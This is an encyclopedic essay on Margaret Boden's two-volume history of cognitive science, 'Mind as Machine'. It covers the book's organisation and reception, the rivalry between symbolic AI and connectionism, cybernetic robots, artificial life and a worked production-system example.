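# Margaret Boden's "Mind as Machine: A History of Cognitive Science" (2006)

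## What the book is, how it is organised and how it is used

Margaret Boden's *Mind as Machine: A History of Cognitive Science* (Oxford University Press, 2006) is a two-volume history of the attempt to explain the mind with ideas taken from computers and control systems. Boden was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who had worked in the field almost from its start and knew many of the people she describes. She told the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane that the book took her nine years to write, and in his interview *Maggie Boden* (2015) she named it as one of the two works she was proudest of.

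Boden meant to become a psychiatrist. She studied medical sciences and then philosophy at Cambridge, taught philosophy at Birmingham, and went to Harvard to study psychology. In 1965 she joined the new University of Sussex, where she stayed for the rest of her career. In the early 1970s she and her colleagues Max Clowes and Aaron Sloman started a Cognitive Studies Programme there, which she believed was the first in the world. It grew into a School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, and the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) names her as its founding dean. She died on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

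### The subject and its revolution

Cognitive science is the interdisciplinary study of mind, with contributions from psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists, anthropologists and computer scientists. Boden defines the field by its ideas, as work that explains mental life in computational or informational terms. In *Mechanical Mind*, a review for *American Scientist*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (2007) lists the questions she wants such work to answer, including how the mind works, how it evolved, whether a machine could be conscious, and how free will or creativity is possible.

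Cognitive science grew out of discontent within American psychology. Early experimental psychologists had relied on trained observers who reported on their own minds, and when two observers disagreed, nobody could tell who was right. Behaviourists rejected such reports, explained behaviour by stimulus, response and reward, and avoided talk of mental states.

By the 1950s some results no longer fitted that scheme, and Carrie Figdor picks out two in *The Rise of Cognitive Science in the 20th Century*. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller showed that people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but can stretch this limit by grouping items together. Ten digits, for example, are hard to remember separately but easy to remember in three groups. Since the digits are the same, the person must be doing something internally that a list of stimuli and responses leaves out. In 1959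 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children's speech follows grammatical rules that they could not have learned just from the speech they hear.

Computers offered a way to say what those internal operations might be. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote a program that proved theorems of logic, and a program is a list of inner steps that anyone can inspect and run. Two meetings in 1956, at Dartmouth College and at MIT, brought the interested people together. In 1960 Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which applied the idea of a program to the whole of psychology. Their basic unit was a loop called TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". Boden explained it to Macfarlane with the example of eating, in which you test whether the thing is sweet or sour, swallow it or spit it out, test again, and stop. She thought the scheme hugely simplistic,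 but she said that the book, which she picked up at Harvard, had changed her life, and she called it the manifesto for cognitive science.

Harman reports that Boden describes the shift from behaviourism to cognitive science as a revolution. The word fits American experimental psychology best because, as Figdor points out, strict behaviourism never took hold in developmental, social or clinical psychology and was not dominant outside the United States. Boden evidently saw this difficulty, since her fifth chapter has sections headed "What sort of revolution was it?" (p. 240) and "Behaviourism softens" (p. 260).

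### Seventeen chapters

The first six chapters run from the prehistory of the subject to its founding. In chapters 7 to 16, Boden follows one strand at a time from its beginnings to about 2005. Chapter 17 is a short look ahead. Her chapter titles are often jokes, so the table adds a plain description to each.

| Chapter | Title | Subject | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setting the Scene | The field's scope; how to write its history | 50 |
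| 2 | Man as Machine: Origins of the Idea | Automata, Descartes, physiology | 80 |
| 3 | Anticipatory Engines | Charles Babbage and the first computers | 37 |
| 4 | Maybe Minds Are Machines Too | Alan Turing; early models of the neurone; cybernetics (the study of feedback and self-regulation) | 69 |
| 5 | Movements Beneath the Mantle | Psychology under behaviourism | 45 |
| 6 | Cognitive Science Comes Together | The 1950s and the founding | 84 |
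| 7 | The Rise of Computational Psychology | Psychological theories stated as information processes | 149 |
| 8 | Mystery of the Missing Discipline | Anthropology | 75 |
| 9 | Transforming Linguistics | Chomsky; language processing by computer | 111 |
| 10 | When GOFAI Was NewFAI | Early symbolic AI (programs that apply explicit rules to symbols) | 121 |
| 11 | Of Bombs and Bombshells | Military money, critics, government reviews | 61 |
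| 12 | Connectionism: Its Birth and Renaissance | Networks of simple units that learn | 119 |
| 13 | Swimming Alongside the Kraken | Later AI, creativity, virtual reality | 108 |
| 14 | From Neurophysiology to Computational Neuroscience | Models of the brain | 137 |
| 15 | A-Life in Embryo | Artificial life: self-organisation, evolution, simple creatures | 87 |
| 16 | Philosophies of Mind as Machine | Philosophy of mind | 110 |
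| 17 | What Next? | Outlook | 9 |

Chapters 10 to 13, on artificial intelligence, take up 409 of the 1,452 pages, more than the 365 that cover everything from ancient automata to the founding of the field. Boden's literary agency, David Higham, describes psychology as the "thematic heart" of cognitive science and says that its core theoretical ideas come from cybernetics and AI. The page counts support both claims, since computational psychology has the longest single chapter and AI has the largest block. The 75 pages on anthropology are surprising, because Figdor, like many others, treats it as a discipline that soon separated from the rest. Boden thought this neglect needed explaining, and she mentioned the inclusion of anthropology when she described the book's purpose to Macfarlane. Chapter 9 brought her the most trouble. Chomsky replied in 2007 that virtually every reference to him in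 the book was fanciful.

Each strand starts from its own beginning, so the reader meets the same people several times. Turing, the clearest case, has sections in chapter 3 (p. 158), chapter 4 (p. 169), chapter 12 on connectionism (p. 886), chapter 15 on embryology (p. 1261) and chapter 16 on whether machines can think (p. 1346). Boden links such passages with bracketed cross-references, which appear to number in the thousands. The book ends with 134 pages of references and separate indexes of subjects and names.

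The outlook is brief for a book of this size. Boden told Macfarlane that in it she picked out a couple of dozen ideas she found exciting. If she had to choose one, she said, it would be work on the architecture of the mind as a whole, or how perception, motive, emotion and thought fit together. In the last section, on pages 1451–2, she asks what became of the "manifesto promises".

### Boden's idea of history

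Boden devotes 32 of the 50 pages in chapter 1 to the writing of history, under the heading "Caveat Narrator" (p. 18). She first warns against Whig history (p. 19), which presents the past as progress towards the present. She then rejects "the Legend" (p. 21), the view of science as a disinterested pursuit in which evidence alone decides the outcome. She also rejects constructivism, the view that scientific facts are the products of social negotiation. Her middle position is that money, rivalry and fashion affect which ideas get a hearing, but a historian may still ask which of those ideas were right.

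She therefore spends most of chapter 11 on defence funding, personal attacks and a damaging government report, which a believer in the Legend would have put in a footnote. Elsewhere she asks outright "What had been achieved?" (p. 980) and "Has GOFAI failed?" (p. 1105), questions that few constructivists would ask.

It is less clear whether she escaped Whig history. Her table of contents shows signs of presentism, a milder form of the same fault, in which present-day concerns decide what matters in the past. Boden's section on Descartes ends with "The prospects for AI" (p. 80), and her account of the eighteenth-century automaton-builder Vaucanson ends with "Robotics, not AI" (p. 86), although nobody in either man's century was asking about AI. She also told Macfarlane that the book is "state of the art" as well as a history, and that each part of it includes contemporary examples. The historian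 Stephen Casper (2010), in *Margaret A Boden, Mind as machine*, found the claims in the last chapter triumphal in tone.

On the central question, though, Boden avoids presentism. As Casper summarises her, she denies that "mind as machine" is an ancient idea. Babbage designed something close to a programmable computer in the nineteenth century but never claimed that it had any bearing on psychology, and Boden does not make that claim for him, whereas a Whig historian would have made him a founder of the field. Her presentism therefore lies mainly in her choice of questions, and much less in her answers. That is a real limitation for a historian of the seventeenth century, but a smaller one for somebody who wants to know where current theories of mind came from.

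### An essay to read or a work to consult

Boden called the book "a historical essay, not an encyclopedia" (p. xxxiii). She thought it was best read whole, though she conceded that many readers would not want to do that, and she hoped that everyone would at least read all of chapter 1. Pasha Parpia, a Sussex colleague who commented on drafts, recalls in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* that she was crafting it as a single entity. The trade description on her agent's site instead calls it a "rich resource" for anyone working on the mind in any discipline.

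The philosopher Vincent Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, 'Mind as Machine'*, thought that it worked neither way. He admired the learning and called the book the crowning achievement of half a century's career. He also called it "not a book for readers". It is too long to read whole, at around a million words by his estimate. Nor can one read it in parts, he argued, because no single section deals with the issue one has come for. He missed a timeline, an overview and suggestions for further reading. The headings annoyed him too: a newcomer who sees "Lighting the Fuse", "Lamps Invisible" and "The Worm Turns" has no way to guess that the chapter is about connectionism. As for the long discussion of history in chapter 1, he asked for whom she had written it. (His larger complaint, that the idea of computation cannot hold the subject together, is a separate matter.)

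Roy Behrens, who teaches art and design, estimated in his review of *Mind as Machine* that a careful reading of the two volumes from beginning to end might take a couple of months. He said he would dip into them instead, whatever Boden said, because that is how he learns best from long books. He found the prose clear and engaging, and the asides sometimes annoying. Because his opinion rests on sampling, it is weak evidence about the whole book, though fairly good evidence about how well it suits dipping. Casper accepted the book's length, saying that Boden was writing for people who read for a living and that they would find it a useful synthesis. Harman found the book highly readable, despite its weight of more than seven pounds. He believed it was the first full-scale history of cognitive science and predicted that future histories "will have to build on this one".

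The best test of Müller's complaint is Boden's own later use of the book. In *GOFAI* (2014), her chapter on symbolic AI for *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, she told readers which parts of *Mind as Machine* to turn to. For symbolic AI she listed the whole of chapters 10, 11 and 13 and parts of four others: the opening sections of chapter 4, on Turing and the early models of the neurone; the section of chapter 6 headed "From Heuristics to Computers"; the sections of chapter 7 on reasoning and vision, with a few pages on personality; and the end of chapter 9, on language processing by computer. These add up to roughly 420 pages across seven chapters. A second list, for cybernetics, connectionism and artificial life, adds about 400 more. In the same bibliography she also used the book as a work of reference, sending readers to section 11.ii to check what the philosopher Hubert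 Dreyfus, AI's best-known early critic, had said about the field's achievements. Müller was right that the material on a given topic is scattered, and a reader without Boden's list would have trouble assembling it, but he was wrong that the parts are of no use separately. He acknowledged that the subject index and cross-references would usually lead to the right place, and the table of contents, which gives a page number for every subsection, helps in much the same way once the reader has worked out the puns in the headings.

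The book's omissions are harder to work around. Harman noted that Boden leaves out data mining and statistical learning theory. Both were already mainstream computer science when she wrote, and anyone tracing the origins of present-day AI will want them. He also listed the psychology of heuristics and biases as an omission, but he seems to have overstated the case, since chapter 7 has seven pages on irrationality and the limits of human reasoning (pp. 444–450).

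Harman's prediction has come true in a modest form. In her own history of the field, Figdor explains that she has no room for precursors and many later figures, and a footnote to that sentence calls Boden's book "authoritative and comprehensive". She refers readers to Boden for the detail but organises her own chapter around five ideas, among them Turing's account of computation and Claude Shannon's measure of information, whereas Boden proceeds discipline by discipline. Figdor defers to the book as a standard work more than she builds on it, which is how scholars commonly treat very large books.

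The notices after Boden's death show a similar regard for the book. The *New York Times* obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (Rosenwald, 2025), named the history and *The Creative Mind* (1990) as her most notable books. In the Cognitive Science Society's collection, the philosopher Blay Whitby called the history "the essential text" for anyone interested in the details of all the disciplines involved. He was a friend and former student of Boden's, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. His report that she carefully checked with him the few points on which he had first-hand knowledge is more useful. The University of Sussex wrote about the school she had founded and did not mention the book.

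Casper predicted that the volumes and the replies to them would matter more as primary sources than as historical scholarship. A tribute by Boden's colleague Steve Torrance already uses the book as a primary source, drawing on a story in the preface to *Mind as Machine* to describe her early years. In 1959, Boden asked her former pathology supervisor whether to stay in medicine or accept the philosophy post at Birmingham. He remarked that his wife's medical degree had helped in getting a larger mortgage. His wife was outside hanging washing at the time, and Boden took the philosophy post.

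## Symbolic AI and connectionism: Boden's history and her verdicts

Boden's chapters on artificial intelligence follow two approaches that competed for decades. Programmers of symbolic AI, or GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), write beliefs and goals into a machine as sentence-like strings of symbols, with explicit rules for deriving new strings from old ones. Connectionists build networks of simple units and store knowledge in the strengths of the connections between them. The two camps fought bitterly over money and prestige, but Boden thought they were closer than most of them realised. *A New History of Cognitive Science*, a blog post from shortly before the book came out, praises her as one of the few writers to trace both approaches to a single 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts.

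### The paper of 1943

McCulloch and Pitts started from a few facts about nerve cells: a neurone either fires or stays silent, it fires only when the excitation reaching it passes a threshold, and some neurones inhibit others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains how they used these facts to model logical operations. If two units send signals to a third, and the third's threshold is so high that it fires only when both of them fire, it computes "and". With a lower threshold, one signal is enough, and the unit computes "or". Inhibition supplies "not", and small networks combine into larger ones that compute more complex formulas. McCulloch and Pitts also proposed that a network with an endless tape, and a device to read and write on it, could compute anything that a Turing machine can.

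Boden discusses McCulloch and Pitts's paper mainly under the heading "Mind as logic machine" (p. 190). John von Neumann drew on it when he showed how to build a general-purpose computer from electronic parts, and symbolic AI was developed on computers of his design. Connectionists adopted the network itself. McCulloch and Pitts soon saw that networks might be better at messier jobs than logic, such as recognising a distorted pattern, and Boden returns to them for this reason to open her chapter on connectionism (p. 887).

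### Symbolic AI and its two obstacles

Much of early symbolic AI consisted of search, which the Computer History Museum describes as trial and error along the possible paths to a solution. Newell and Simon's theorem prover worked backwards from the formula it had to prove, looking for axioms and earlier theorems that implied it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Arthur Samuel of IBM applied search to checkers in the early 1950s, and according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, his program was soon beating him.

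Planning programs added a way of choosing what to try. The program compares the present situation with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. If it cannot yet perform that action, it makes the missing condition a new goal. For example, to read a letter in a locked drawer, it needs the key, so it first plans how to fetch the key. A programmer can see every step and why the program took it. This was the great attraction for psychologists, who could now state a theory of reasoning precisely enough to run it as a program. Harman reports that Boden considers AI models extraordinarily important for the development of psychology.

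Boden's headings reflect a change of strategy, from "The Search for Generality" (p. 739) to "The Need for Knowledge" (p. 775). General methods of reasoning achieved little without facts about a particular subject, so programmers interviewed specialists and wrote the specialists' knowledge down as "if–then" rules. The resulting expert systems gave medical and other advice. Some could also learn. In a 1980 experiment that Boden cites in her later chapter *GOFAI* (2014), Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one from an expert's advice and one that a program derived from examples. The program's rules gave better diagnoses.

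Harman picks out two obstacles from this part of the book. One was the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at each step, there are 1,000 possible three-step plans, 10 billion ten-step plans and a million billion fifteen-step plans. A computer that checked a million plans a second would take a millisecond to check the three-step plans, nearly three hours for the ten-step plans and more than thirty years for the fifteen-step plans. Rules of thumb reduced the number of plans to check, but in most cases methods that had worked in small "toy" worlds still failed in realistic ones.

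The other was the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in a 1969 paper. Boden uses the paper's title as one of her headings (p. 769). Suppose a program stores the facts that a block is on the table, the lamp is on and the door is shut, along with a rule that moving the block to the shelf puts it on the shelf. Any person would say that the lamp is still on after the move, but nothing in the program's facts and rules implies it. The programmer can add a statement that moving blocks does not affect lamps, but a world with 50 actions and 200 facts might need as many as 10,000 such statements. Harman notes that the problem disappears in chess, because the program can assume that every piece stays where it is until somebody moves or captures it. In ordinary life that assumption often fails, as when moving a tray also moves the cup on it.

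Researchers answered with default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. For example, a program treats a bird as able to fly until it receives the information that the bird is a penguin. The most ambitious answer was CYC, a project to write down enough common sense for a machine to learn the rest by reading (p. 1007). Other researchers lost faith in logic altogether. In 1987 Drew McDermott, until then one of its leading advocates in AI, concluded that most reasoning is not even roughly deductive.

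### How a perceptron computes

Connectionists hoped to avoid writing the rules. Their best-known early machine was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which Boden introduces on page 903. The simplest perceptron is a single unit with several inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

With two inputs, both weighted 1, and a threshold of 1.5, the perceptron computes "and". To compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, its weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* would have to meet a condition for each row of the table.

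| Inputs | Sum with weights 1 and 1 | Output at threshold 1.5 ("and") | Output needed for "exclusive or" | Condition for "exclusive or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

The second and third conditions together give *a* + *b* > 2*t*. The first condition means *t* is not negative, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and therefore *a* + *b* > *t*. The last condition requires the opposite, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all the conditions.

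An extra layer of units solves the problem. One unit in the middle computes "or", another computes "and", and they send their outputs to a final unit with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. The final unit fires when "or" is true and "and" is false, which is "exclusive or".

Perceptrons were appealing because they could find their own weights. After each mistake, the training rule changes each weight by the error multiplied by that weight's input and by a small number called the learning rate. For example, a unit learning "or" might start with a threshold of 0.5, two weights of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.2. Given the inputs 1 and 0, it reaches only 0.4 and wrongly outputs 0, so the rule raises the first weight to 0.6. The same mistake on 0 and 1 raises the second weight to 0.6, and the unit then gets all four cases right. Rosenblatt proved that his rule will always find suitable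 weights if any exist. No weights let a single unit compute "exclusive or", and the rule could not train units in a middle layer because nobody had specified the right output for them.

### Minsky and Papert

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could and could not do. They proved the limits of networks without a middle layer and speculated that nobody would find a way to train networks with one. Boden calls them "the devilish duo" (p. 911) under the heading "Attack Without Apology", and she titles a later subsection "Intransigence" (p. 916). For more than a decade afterwards, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded mostly symbolic AI.

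Boden asks "Were they to blame?" (p. 921). Papert (1988) had already answered the charge in a humorous essay, *One AI or Many?* He admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky had thought practical work on networks was wasting money and effort. But he said that more than half of *Perceptrons* reported things that perceptrons do well. For instance, a small perceptron can tell triangles from squares, although only a very large one can learn whether a figure is all in one piece. He thought other researchers had treated a study of particular tasks as a verdict on all networks because they wanted one mechanism to explain all intelligence.

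Papert was defending himself, so his admission of hostility is stronger evidence than his excuses. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines they analysed but wrong about the ones they only guessed at, and that wrong guess damaged connectionism. It was not the only cause, because connectionists had no good reply until somebody could train a middle layer, and the slow computers of the time would have held back large networks anyway.

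A few researchers carried on during the 1970s, a period Boden covers under the heading "Behind the Scenes" (p. 928). They needed back-propagation, a method that compares the network's output with the right answer and then works backwards, estimating how much each middle unit contributed to the total error and adjusting the weights that feed it. The units need a smooth response instead of an all-or-nothing threshold, so that a slight change in a weight produces a slight change in the output. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986. Boden rightly titles one subsection "Backprop anticipated" (p. 953), since Paul Werbos had described the method for networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in 1970.

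Also in 1986, Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published a two-volume collection of network models that Boden calls "the bible" (p. 945). It included models of memory, speech recognition and the learning of past tenses. The past-tense model became famous because, as it learned, it made mistakes much like those of children who say "goed", although nobody had given it a rule for adding "-ed". Networks had other attractions for a theorist of the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they often keep working after losing some of their connections, and they cope with imperfect input that would make an ordinary program fail.

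Papert was less impressed. He pointed out that a network in the collection needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn "exclusive or", a task with only four cases.

### Money and critics

Chapter 11 interrupts the technical history to explain who funded the research and who attacked it. According to Harman, the American government provided much of its funding in the hope of military uses, and in the 1980s the funders switched from symbolic AI to connectionism. They thought symbolic AI had stagnated, and back-propagation had made networks attractive again. Boden also discusses the ethics of military funding in sections on the "Star Wars" missile-defence programme (p. 832) and on dirty hands (p. 835).

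In Britain the crisis came in 1973, when the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council. He found that it had fallen far short of its promises, named the combinatorial explosion as a main reason, and especially criticized work with robots. Funding shrank. Boden heads her discussion of the report "A badly guided missile" (p. 865). But Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion, and Boden was hardly neutral, since she and her colleagues were building up their programme at Sussex at the time.

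Funding recovered because the American and British governments feared Japanese competition. In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers designed for logical reasoning, and the other two governments responded with large programmes of their own. Boden discusses the British recovery under the heading "Lighthill laid to rest" (p. 879). The Japanese project ended without producing the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for, and the obstacles that Lighthill had complained of were still there.

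Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI in 1965, when he compared it to alchemy. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), he wrote that it was clear "to all but a few diehards" that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, though he granted that this did not show it to be impossible. In 2014 Boden recommended his book as a well-written statement of the philosophical objections, but warned that its account of AI's practical achievements is "not always reliable".

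### How her judgements have fared

Near the end of chapter 13 Boden asks "Has GOFAI failed?" (p. 1105). The answer depends on what symbolic AI was for. Her 2014 chapter distinguishes technological AI, which aims to build useful systems, from psychological AI, which aims to explain the mind and sometimes to build a real one. Symbolic AI has plainly succeeded by the first standard, since route planners, scheduling programs and the software that checks mathematical proofs all descend from it. It has not succeeded as a way of building general intelligence, and here Dreyfus's 1992 verdict has held up better than Boden's defence. The systems that can now hold a conversation, write long programs and prove hard theorems are large neural networks whose common sense was not hand-coded as rules.

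Boden's judgement of the critics has held up less well. In the same chapter she lists the 1988 collection *The Artificial Intelligence Debate* and says it underestimates symbolic AI "while overestimating" connectionism. This may have been fair to the networks of 1988, but she was writing two years after the turning point. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students entered a large network, trained by back-propagation, in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Networks then came to dominate speech recognition, translation and eventually most of AI. Boden's description of the collection is also a little unfair, since it includes an essay by Papert, who expected neither side to win. His forecast has held up poorly too, since networks of much the same design now handle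 text, images and computer code.

Boden did better as a historian of connectionism than as a judge of its prospects. In 2006 many specialists in machine learning regarded neural networks as a dead end, but she gave them one of the longest chapters in the book. In 2024 John Hopfield and Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made today's networks possible. Hopfield had shown in 1982 how a network can store memories as stable states and settle into the nearest one when given a damaged version of a memory. Hinton and colleagues built on this in the Boltzmann machine. Readers can still learn about this work from chapter 12, which has sections on the physicists (p. 936) and on the Boltzmann machine (p. 948).

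Her belief that the two approaches belong together has also held up, at least in engineering. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a network to propose promising steps in a proof, which kept the combinatorial explosion under control, and a symbolic program to check that the steps were correct.

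The book does not explain why networks that had disappointed for so long began to work. Harman complained that Boden left out data mining, which is the search for patterns in large stores of data, and statistical learning theory, which studies when a rule that fits the examples seen so far will also fit new ones, and how many examples that takes. He had just published a book on the theory with Sanjeev Kulkarni, so he had reason to find the gap important, but he was right. The famous version of back-propagation was already 26 years old in 2012. Networks improved mainly because researchers now had over a million labelled photographs to train on, and processors fast enough to use them. A history that follows ideas and personalities, as Boden's does, easily misses this kind of change. Leaving out the theory matters less than leaving out the data, because the theory in its classical form gave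 little reason to expect that such enormous networks would do well on new examples.

Chapter 17 contains few forecasts that can be checked. Boden devotes about three pages to what is unpredictable and one to what is predictable, then turns to the ideas she finds promising (pp. 1444–1451). Her favourite among these, the architecture of the whole mind, is still an open question. Harman quotes her as saying that we are "a very long way from a plausible understanding of the mind's architecture", let alone a computer model of it. Engineers have since trained bigger networks on more data and so made machines far more capable than she expected, without first working out any such architecture. Psychologists have not settled whether those networks also explain anything about human minds.

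## Whether computation unites cybernetics, psychology and artificial life

Boden's thesis applies easily to symbolic programs and neural networks, because both run on computers. She defines cognitive science as the study of mind as machine, with most of its questions from psychology and most of its theories from AI. The underlying hypothesis, which Casper quotes in *Margaret A Boden, Mind as machine*, is that one scientific theory might explain "processes in both minds and mindlike artefacts" (p. 168). The thesis is harder to apply to cybernetics, whose early machines had no programs, and to artificial life, part of which does not concern minds.

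### Tortoises and the Homeostat

In 1949 the British physiologist William Grey Walter began to build small wheeled robots, which he called tortoises, from war-surplus parts and bits of old alarm clocks. Each had two valves, the forerunners of transistors, which in effect served as two neurones. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden gives the rules that linked light to the two motors.

| Light on the photocell | Drive motor | Steering motor |
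|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed |
| Moderate | Full speed | Off |
| Strong | Full speed | Half speed |

Grey Walter's tortoise had a photocell that turned with its steering. In the dark, the tortoise crept along in loops while the cell swept the room. When the cell faced a lamp, the steering cut out and the tortoise ran straight ahead. If it drifted off course, the cell lost the lamp and the steering started again, so the next sweep found it. In the strong light close to the lamp, the steering came back on at half speed and the tortoise swung away. This is feedback, because the tortoise's movement changes the light that reaches the cell, which in turn changes the movement. The tortoise did not get stuck between two equal lamps, because the sweep always reached one first. Grey Walter had not given it a rule for circling lamps or for choosing between them.

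The psychiatrist Ross Ashby's Homeostat of 1948 could change its own connections. The historian of science Andrew Pickering (2010) describes each unit as turning an input current into an output current, using a needle that dipped into water with a voltage across it. Ashby wired four units together so that each disturbed the other three. While a unit's needle stayed near the middle, its connections stayed as they were. If the needle swung too far, a stepping switch moved through its 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, until the needle settled. If an experimenter reversed a wire, the machine would search until it was stable again. Four switches give a manageable 390,625 combinations, but ten would give about 95 trillion, so blind search of this kind runs into the same combinatorial explosion that defeated symbolic planners.

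Ashby, Grey Walter and Turing belonged to the Ratio Club, a London dining club of about twenty scientists that barred professors so members could speculate freely. Boden ends her chapter on this period with a section called "Schism" (p. 232), about a split between people interested in adaptation and those interested in meaning. The first group studied how an animal or machine keeps itself going in changing surroundings. The second wanted to know how a mind represents words, concepts and propositions, and turned to the digital computer.

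Information theory illustrates the split. Shannon measured how much information a signal carries and ignored what it means, so the toss of a coin carries one bit whether it settles a tennis serve or an inheritance. Boden argues in *Information and Cognitive Science* that psychologists welcomed the theory partly because they took "information" in its everyday sense, which let them talk about mental contents again. But Shannon asked whether a signal would reach the receiver, while psychologists wanted to know what happened inside the receiver afterwards. She concludes that his theory was a powerful catalyst but could never have been a core part of the mature science.

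Cybernetics faded in the 1960s. An Open University course author who worked in AI in the mid-1980s remembers colleagues dismissing it with a shrug. He or she suggests that it lost out because it spanned too many disciplines, aimed more at understanding than at useful products, had weak technology and faced rivals for funding. Boden adds two reasons specific to Grey Walter, whose tortoises most scientists regarded as toys for nearly thirty years. The newspapers loved the tortoises, which put off serious scientists, and Walter never wrote a full account of the theory behind them. His father drafted both his books from notes and conversations.

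### Artificial life

The study of adaptation revived in the late 1980s under the name of artificial life, but Boden's chapter 15 begins much earlier. In 1952 Turing asked how a ball of identical cells could develop into an animal with distinct parts. He proved that diffusion, which normally evens out differences, can also create them if two chemicals react with each other and one spreads faster.

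His simplest example has two cells, each containing chemicals X and Y. The reaction produces X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X speeds up the production of both chemicals and Y slows it down. With one unit of each chemical in each cell, both rates are zero and nothing changes. Each chemical leaks from the cell with more of it to the cell with less, at 0.5 times the difference for X and 4.5 times the difference for Y. Suppose that by chance the first cell has slightly more than one unit of each chemical (1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y) and the second has slightly less (0.94 of X and 0.98 of Y).

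| First cell | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Production by the reaction | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Leakage to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net rate of change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The second cell changes at the same rates in the opposite direction, so the two cells grow steadily less alike. This happens because most of the extra Y leaks away before it can limit X. Without the leak, Y would build up and bring both chemicals back to one unit. In a ring of many cells, the same process produces evenly spaced peaks, which might mark where tentacles or spots will form. In 2012 biologists reported evidence that a mechanism of this kind spaces the digits in a mouse's paw.

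John von Neumann studied how a machine could build a copy of itself. If the machine contains a full description of itself, that description seems to need a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions for building a new machine, then copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy into the new machine. Living cells use DNA in both ways, but von Neumann worked out the logic before biologists knew the structure of DNA. An error in copying the description can produce offspring that differ from the parent and still reproduce, which is necessary for evolution.

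At Sussex in the 1990s, Boden's colleagues Inman Harvey, Phil Husbands and Dave Cliff evolved controllers for robots. They started with random strings of digits, each specifying the wiring of a small network and the parts of the camera image that would feed it. They tested every string on a robot, bred new strings from the best ones with a few random changes, and repeated the process. One of the resulting robots could tell a white triangle from a white rectangle by comparing the brightness of two patches of the image, a method no engineer had thought of.

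Boden asks "Why the delay?" (p. 1271) about von Neumann's work, and much of the answer is in a later heading, "Awaiting the computers" (p. 1278). Evolving a controller takes thousands of trials, too many for the machines of the 1950s. Bad luck also contributed, since von Neumann died in 1957 and his manuscript was not published until 1966. When roboticists finally took up such ideas, they found that Grey Walter had anticipated them. In a manuscript of about 1961, he explained how a robot tortoise uses four reflexes, some of which override others, to get round an obstacle and reach a light. Boden considers this equivalent to the "subsumption architecture" of modern behaviour-based robots.

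Boden's title for the chapter, "A-Life in Embryo", is suitably modest. Artificial-life researchers have shown that simple processes can produce lifelike order, but less often that a particular organism works that way. Barbara Webb's robot crickets, which Boden covers under "Playing cricket" (p. 1292), are among the better exceptions. A female cricket has to find a male of her own species by his song. Webb's robot turned towards whichever side responded first, and its circuits responded properly only to the right song, so it needed no separate step for recognising the male. Biologists can check that proposal against real crickets. Boden had argued in 1999 that creatures existing only in software are not alive, because they have no metabolism.

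### A theory of problem-solving

Chapter 7, on computational psychology, has a section on reasoning that starts with "Simon's ant" (p. 429). Herbert Simon had remarked that an ant crossing a beach follows a complicated path mostly because the beach is complicated. The same is true of Grey Walter's robot tortoises moving among lamps and furniture. On this point at least, Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, agreed with the cyberneticians.

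Newell and Simon's own theory of reasoning was the production system. It consists of a list of if–then rules, called productions, and a short-term store of what the person has in mind. On each cycle, the system selects one rule whose "if" part matches something in the store and carries out its "then" part. This changes the store, so a different rule may match next.

One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which every letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A rule for adding known digits applies to the right-hand column, where 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. The next column is L + L + 1, which must be odd, so a rule about odd numbers adds "R is odd" to the store. In the left-hand column, R is 5 plus something, so R must be 7 or 9. In another column, O + E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9. Since T is already 0, E is 9, so R is 7.

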